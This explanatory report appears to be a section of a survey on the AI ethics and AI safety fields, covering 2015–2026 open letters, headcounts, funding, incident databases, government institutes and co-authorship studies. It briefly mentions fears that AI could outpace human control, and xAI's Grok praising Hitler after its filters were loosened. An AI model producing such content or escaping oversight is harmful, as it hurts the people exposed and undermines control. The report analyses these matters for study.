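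The institute also has ties to the people and companies involved. Russell helped with the pause letter, and Revanur's organisation has campaigned with the institute. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's directors, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Viktoriya Krakovna, another director, has worked as a researcher at DeepMind. The directors do not assign the grades, and Anthropic's C+ does not suggest favouritism. Publishing each expert's grades would still make the results easier to trust.

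### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that work, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

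All 1,134 people on the list at launch worked for companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories in a copy of the launch-day list, almost a quarter of the total, so some employees may have worried about signing openly. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

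In a "prisoner's dilemma", each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The signatories described their own position this way when they wrote of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The institute's staff had guessed this in 2023, and now the companies' own scientists confirmed it.

| Letter | Request | Main signatories | What the leading companies did |
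|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Academics and company founders; later over 8,000 people | DeepMind's founders signed |
| March 2023 | A six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | Over 30,000 people, including Musk and Bengio | None announced a pause |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | Over 134,000 people from left and right | Their chief executives did not sign |
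| July 2026 | Tools to pace automated AI development | Over 1,200 employees of AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The letters of 2015 and 2026 both asked for preparation and left the hard decisions for later. But in 2015 the signatories presented AI's dangers as a subject for research and asked nothing of any government. In 2026 people building AI systems wrote that they might lose control of them, and asked a government to help create ways to slow their own employers. These signatories were only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn and quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

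### Broad agreement or a sharp demand

The 2025 statement demanded a ban on superintelligence and still attracted far more signatures than the vague letter of 2015. However, the demand deterred people who would have had to comply with it. The head of a laboratory who signs has to stop work or look dishonest, while someone outside the industry can sign without giving anything up. Company leaders signed in 2015 and 2026, when the request let them continue as before.

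Mowshowitz thinks the employees' letter went about as far as it could without losing important signatories. It distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, used "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not mention extinction. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with one another. Gao wanted companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive, while a colleague at OpenAI who also signed said he was against stopping.

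Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the joint statement's wording hides the danger. The signatories wrote of time to "address emerging risks". Many of them may have meant the risk of machines replacing humanity, but a politician could take the phrase to mean better security after the Hugging Face break-in. Soares compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will probably collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. His criticism matters most if officials act on the milder reading and prepare only for break-ins.

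A vague letter can be useful when a subject lacks standing, as AI safety did in 2015, because it shows funders and junior researchers that respected people take the subject seriously. By 2026 AI safety had standing, so the employees' letter was useful mainly as testimony from inside the companies. It gives governments much less practical guidance than the 2023 letter did. Officials who want to pace AI development would still have to choose a limit, such as the institute's computation threshold, and find a way to check that companies in the United States and China kept to it.

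## How large the field is now, who pays for it and how it is divided

People who measure the field today often use the term "responsible AI", which covers AI ethics and much of AI safety. AI companies and consulting firms began using it in 2017 for their work on making products fair, safe and private, according to *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025). Academics, governments and campaigners later adopted the term for wider purposes. Definitions of the term differ, so estimates of the field's size vary widely.

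### Papers at leading conferences

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, uses a keyword search to count responsible AI papers at six leading conferences. The count rose from 329 in 2019 to 992 in 2023, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, and the other two are FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

Most of this growth reflects the growth of AI research as a whole. About 8% of papers accepted at the four general conferences in 2025 dealt with responsible AI, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. At the AAAI's conference, the share fell from about 13% to 8% in one year.

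The keyword search also misses relevant work. It found only 67% of the papers at FAccT, although the whole conference is about the subject. The trend is therefore more reliable than the totals.

Security and safety is now the largest subject, with 641 papers in 2025, up 23% in a year. Fairness and bias had 462, up 13%. A paper can count under both. Authors in China contributed to 812 of the year's papers and authors in the United States to 394. In 2024 the United States had led by 788 to 322. The American figure halved while the total number of papers rose by 19%, a change too sudden to interpret with confidence without another year of data.

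### Organisations and staff

By one estimate, organisations focused on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate covers 68 active technical organisations and 45 others, including charities, university groups, government bodies and some company teams.

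The figure could be too high or too low, because it rests on web searches and guesses based on organisations' websites. It includes ten people at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, though a staff member there put the number at about 18. It includes 25 at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, though a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It counts one organisation twice and omits many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Part of the rise since 2022 comes from a more thorough search.

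Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She was looking at safety staffing at AI companies, so her estimate does not contradict the larger one.

There seems to be no comparable headcount for AI ethics. Many of the people who do this work are in law faculties, newsrooms, civil rights groups and compliance departments, which also work on other subjects. The specialist organisations are small. AI Now lists 21 people. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that assesses companies' AI systems, has fewer than 50 employees and had revenue of $1.74 million in 2024, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Datasphere Initiative's *Datasphere Governance Atlas 2025* (2025) lists 358 organisations and 62 funders in the neighbouring field of data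 governance, so a similar directory for AI ethics would be possible.

Counting authors gives a much larger total. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 20,690 people who had written papers on ethics or safety for twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 4,564 of them had written more than one, so the larger figure includes anyone who wrote a single paper and then left the field.

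Businesses have also taken on responsible AI work. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Over the same period, the share that put a dedicated AI governance role in charge of this work rose from 14% to 17%. Stanford HAI announced that AI governance roles "grew 17%", which does not match these figures.

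### More incidents and less transparency

The field's growth has not clearly improved how companies behave. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Over the same period, the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100.

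These figures do not by themselves show that the field failed. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded.

If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, then incidents per use fell by 22%. If journalists and researchers became better at noticing harm, the true rate fell further. Some of the rise in recorded incidents may therefore come from the field's own work, since recording harm is one of its aims.

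The number of incidents also depends heavily on how they are counted. Human editors review each case in the AI Incident Database, which makes the records more reliable but favours prominent stories in English. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that both show a sharp rise, so the increase in reported incidents is probably not just a result of one counting method.

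The incidents also differ in who could have prevented them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after the company loosened its filters, and a careful internal review might have prevented this. Earlier that year, fraudsters, over whom ethics institutes have little control, used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him.

Transparency may also have fallen less than the average scores did. The 2025 index used new criteria and included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which were not in the 2024 edition and all scored 32 or less. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall in the average. The new criteria may explain some of the rest. Still, there is no sign in the scores that companies became more open, and low scores are not inevitable, since IBM scored 95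 while xAI scored 14.

Judging the field's effect would require estimating what companies would have done without it. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they could look for narrower evidence, such as whether companies fix a problem sooner after a published audit than after a private complaint.

### Who pays

The field's money comes from very different sources. The table gives an example of each main one, but the amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they cannot be added together.

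| Source | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Call for technical AI safety research, 2025 | About $40 million |
| Foundation coalitions | Humanity AI, formed by ten foundations in October 2025 | $500 million over five years |
| Public programmes | BRAID in the UK, 2022 to 2028 | £15.9 million |
| Companies | Budgets for responsible AI at firms with revenue of $30 billion or more | At least $25 million at 41% of them |
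| Wealth from AI firms | OpenAI Foundation's commitment to health and AI resilience, October 2025 | $25 billion |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most important funder of AI safety. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation can support risky work for years without waiting for a government or company to recognise its value. But a researcher whose idea does not interest its staff has few other places to apply, and applicants have a reason to describe their work in terms of catastrophic risk. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so some grantees study a company in which their main donor had a stake.

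The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network lead Humanity AI, whose priorities include democracy, education, work and culture. It will probably fund more work on how AI affects people's lives than on how to control a very capable system. Like AI Now, its grantees will be free to criticise companies, but they are less likely to criticise the foundations that fund them.

BRAID, short for Bridging Responsible AI Divides, brings philosophers, artists and designers into responsible AI. It has a budget of about £2.7 million a year for six years. The British government initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, more than six times BRAID's total budget. Public money gives researchers independence from companies but leaves them exposed to changes in ministers' priorities.

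Companies probably spend the most on day-to-day work. A single company budget of $25 million is almost as large as the total the Harvard and MIT initiative raised. According to Stanford HAI, the money pays for specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. It therefore helps companies answer questions such as whether a product complies with the law, but rarely whether they should sell it. Companies can also end this spending quickly. Tollon and Vallor report that Google DeepMind, Meta, Twitter (now X) and Microsoft disbanded responsible AI teams after the race to sell generative AI began.

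Wealth from AI companies may soon exceed the field's other sources of funding. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and its $25 billion commitment is far larger than any earlier gift to the field, although much of it is for medical research. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and the listing could also turn employees and early investors into major donors. A charity that depends on such gifts has more to spend when AI companies do well, and its donors would be poorer if a campaign stopped the development of more powerful models. The charity therefore has a reason to prefer making AI safer over building less of it. Individuals can still act against this incentive. Jaan Tallinn, for example, invested in Anthropic and still helps to direct the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence.

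Funding affects methods as well as topics. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in ethics and safety and interviewed 17, asking what kept people from doing research with human subjects, such as experiments or interviews. Lack of time ranked first and lack of funding second. One interviewee had abandoned a study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. At those prices, one study of how people respond to chatbots can cost as much as hundreds of papers that only test the chatbots' answers, so the field knows much more about the answers than about their effects on people.

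### Government institutes and the United Nations

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, while governments were starting their own institutes. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute in late October 2023, and the United States followed within days. These institutes test advanced models and advise governments on the risks. Stanford HAI lists fully operational ones in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and others at various stages in countries including India, France, Canada and Brazil. Most have no power to stop a company from releasing a model. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it can also enforce the AI Act.

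Governments soon dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The international network of institutes also dropped the word from its name in December. Tollon and Vallor, who work for BRAID, write that the British change also narrowed the institute's mission to exclude unfair bias and free speech. BRAID has an interest in defining the subject broadly, but the government itself said that the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. The institute continued to study how people could lose control of AI, so the change hurt AI ethics more than AI safety.

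The United Nations created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write a yearly summary of research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, without recommending policies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can bind a country or a company, but they give countries without an institute of their own a regular place in discussions that the OECD and the G7 had mostly reserved for rich countries.

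### How far apart ethics and safety are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI ethics and AI safety through co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that were not really about either subject, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was

safety terms ÷ (safety terms + ethics terms).

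The researchers scored each paper from 0, if it matched only ethics terms, to 1, if it matched only safety terms, and counted anything in between as mixed. By this measure, 2,874 papers were about safety, 2,959 about ethics and only 609, or 9.5%, about both. The researchers scored authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same field. They also report that 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics specialists' collaborations stayed within their field. The three percentages fit together exactly if collaborations involving mixed authors, who had used terms from both fields, are left out. The result therefore shows that specialists in one field rarely write with specialists in the other, but it doesn't cover mixed authors, who made up 51% of authors with at least two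 papers.

Someone with ten papers on safety counts as mixed if one of them uses a single term from the ethics list, so the share of regular authors who work seriously in both fields may be less than half. Specialists do tend to collaborate within their own field. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within it.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who link the two fields through co-authorship. If Ana and Chloe have each written a paper with Ben, for example, Ben links them. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics specialists. Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people.

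Their own check weakens that conclusion. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the best-connected 5% still lay on 86.4% of the routes. Almost all of the concentration arises because a few researchers write with a great many people, as in most sciences. A different test gives better evidence that the two fields are distant from each other, though not cut off. Chains of no more than five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics specialist, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

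### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined papers from both groups to see what each thinks of the other's work, which co-authorship cannot show. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to read each paper, in full where the text was available, and score it from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discussed the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both. They then used the two scores to sort the papers into four categories.

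| Way of treating the other field | What the papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Do not discuss it in any depth | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Set both fields' concerns side by side and avoid the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Address the disagreements and work on a shared problem | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's way of seeing the subject | 32 |

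Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but refusal cannot be inferred from the scores. A paper on how a robot copes with a faulty camera need not discuss racial discrimination, yet it falls into the same category as a paper by researchers who dislike ethicists. The figure is much stronger evidence of specialisation in research than of hostility.

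Open hostility between AI ethics and safety research is rare. About 1.5% of ethics papers confronted safety research, and 0.3% of safety papers confronted ethics. Some ethics papers argued that fear of losing control assumes abilities that many AI systems lack. These figures exclude scholars' arguments outside journals, such as those over the 2023 pause letter.

The classifications are only moderately reliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores often differed from the model's. They then read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, which raised agreement but made the check less independent.

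The two fields engage with each other most often over human values. About a third of the confronting and bridging papers dealt with how to teach AI systems what people want, or with moral reasoning, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged ones. A bridging paper might use a safety technique to study whose values a chatbot should follow, while a confronting paper might argue that no technique can combine the values of people who disagree. None of the 91 confronting and bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, a subject of about 20% of disengaged papers.

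### AI safety as a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offered a sociological explanation for the separation in their 2024 paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Newcomers learn its ideas from career advisers and web forums. Forecasts of powerful AI make the problem look urgent, research papers turn it into technical questions, and prizes reward people who work on them. People who join through one of these activities go on to take part in the others.

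Parts of this description are easy to confirm. MATS, a large training programme, reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. It is harder to tell whether such a close community checks its own claims well enough. The host of the podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* introduces the community as one "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency", which goes further than the evidence. A close community can reach correct conclusions, as epidemiologists sometimes do, and other academic fields also recruit students, set priorities and give prizes.

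For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations openly. The sample is very small, one person classified the papers, and Navaie did not compare them with other AI research, where independent checks may be just as rare. The lack of checks matters more in safety, however, because companies may rely on such claims when deciding to release a system.

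### Should the two fields merge?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety research. On this view, a study of biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as a study of deceptive superintelligence, and funders should compare the two on their merits. Many safety researchers define the field more narrowly, around future catastrophes, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this draws an arbitrary line.

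Another argument for working together is practical, since a solution to one field's problem can make the other's worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models less fair to marginalised groups. A filter that removes insults may also remove minority members' posts about the insults they receive. A team that tests only for toxicity will call the filter a success. Roytburg and Miller therefore want shared tests that a system passes only if it is both hard to misuse and fair to different groups. They wrote for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together, so their audience already favoured the idea.

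People who prefer separation worry that a merger would be unequal. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that at the association's 2026 conference "the safety groups have money and presence". If a joint fund paid for whatever its largest donors considered most urgent, work on welfare systems or policing could lose funding to work on catastrophe. Some ethicists already complain that it loses public attention in the same way. Some engineers worry instead that calls for justice are too general to guide the design of a system.

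Separate fields can also catch each other's mistakes. Ethicists were right that discrimination deserved attention when much of the safety agenda left it out. Safety researchers were right to study how AI might escape control, which many ethicists called science fiction. A single community with one set of funders and reviewers might have dismissed either subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept much of this argument. They recommend that the two communities work together on particular problems, such as what a safety test can prove, but do not propose merging them or their philosophies.

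That plan is more convincing because it keeps the benefits of cooperation, which come mainly from working on shared problems, and avoids the dangers, which come mainly from sharing a budget. Two teams can test the same model for bias and deception and publish the results together while keeping separate funders. Technical researchers are the people most needed for this work, but they may be the hardest to recruit. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, they collaborated across disciplines less than researchers in governance or the social sciences, even though most participants came through a conference meant to encourage such collaboration.
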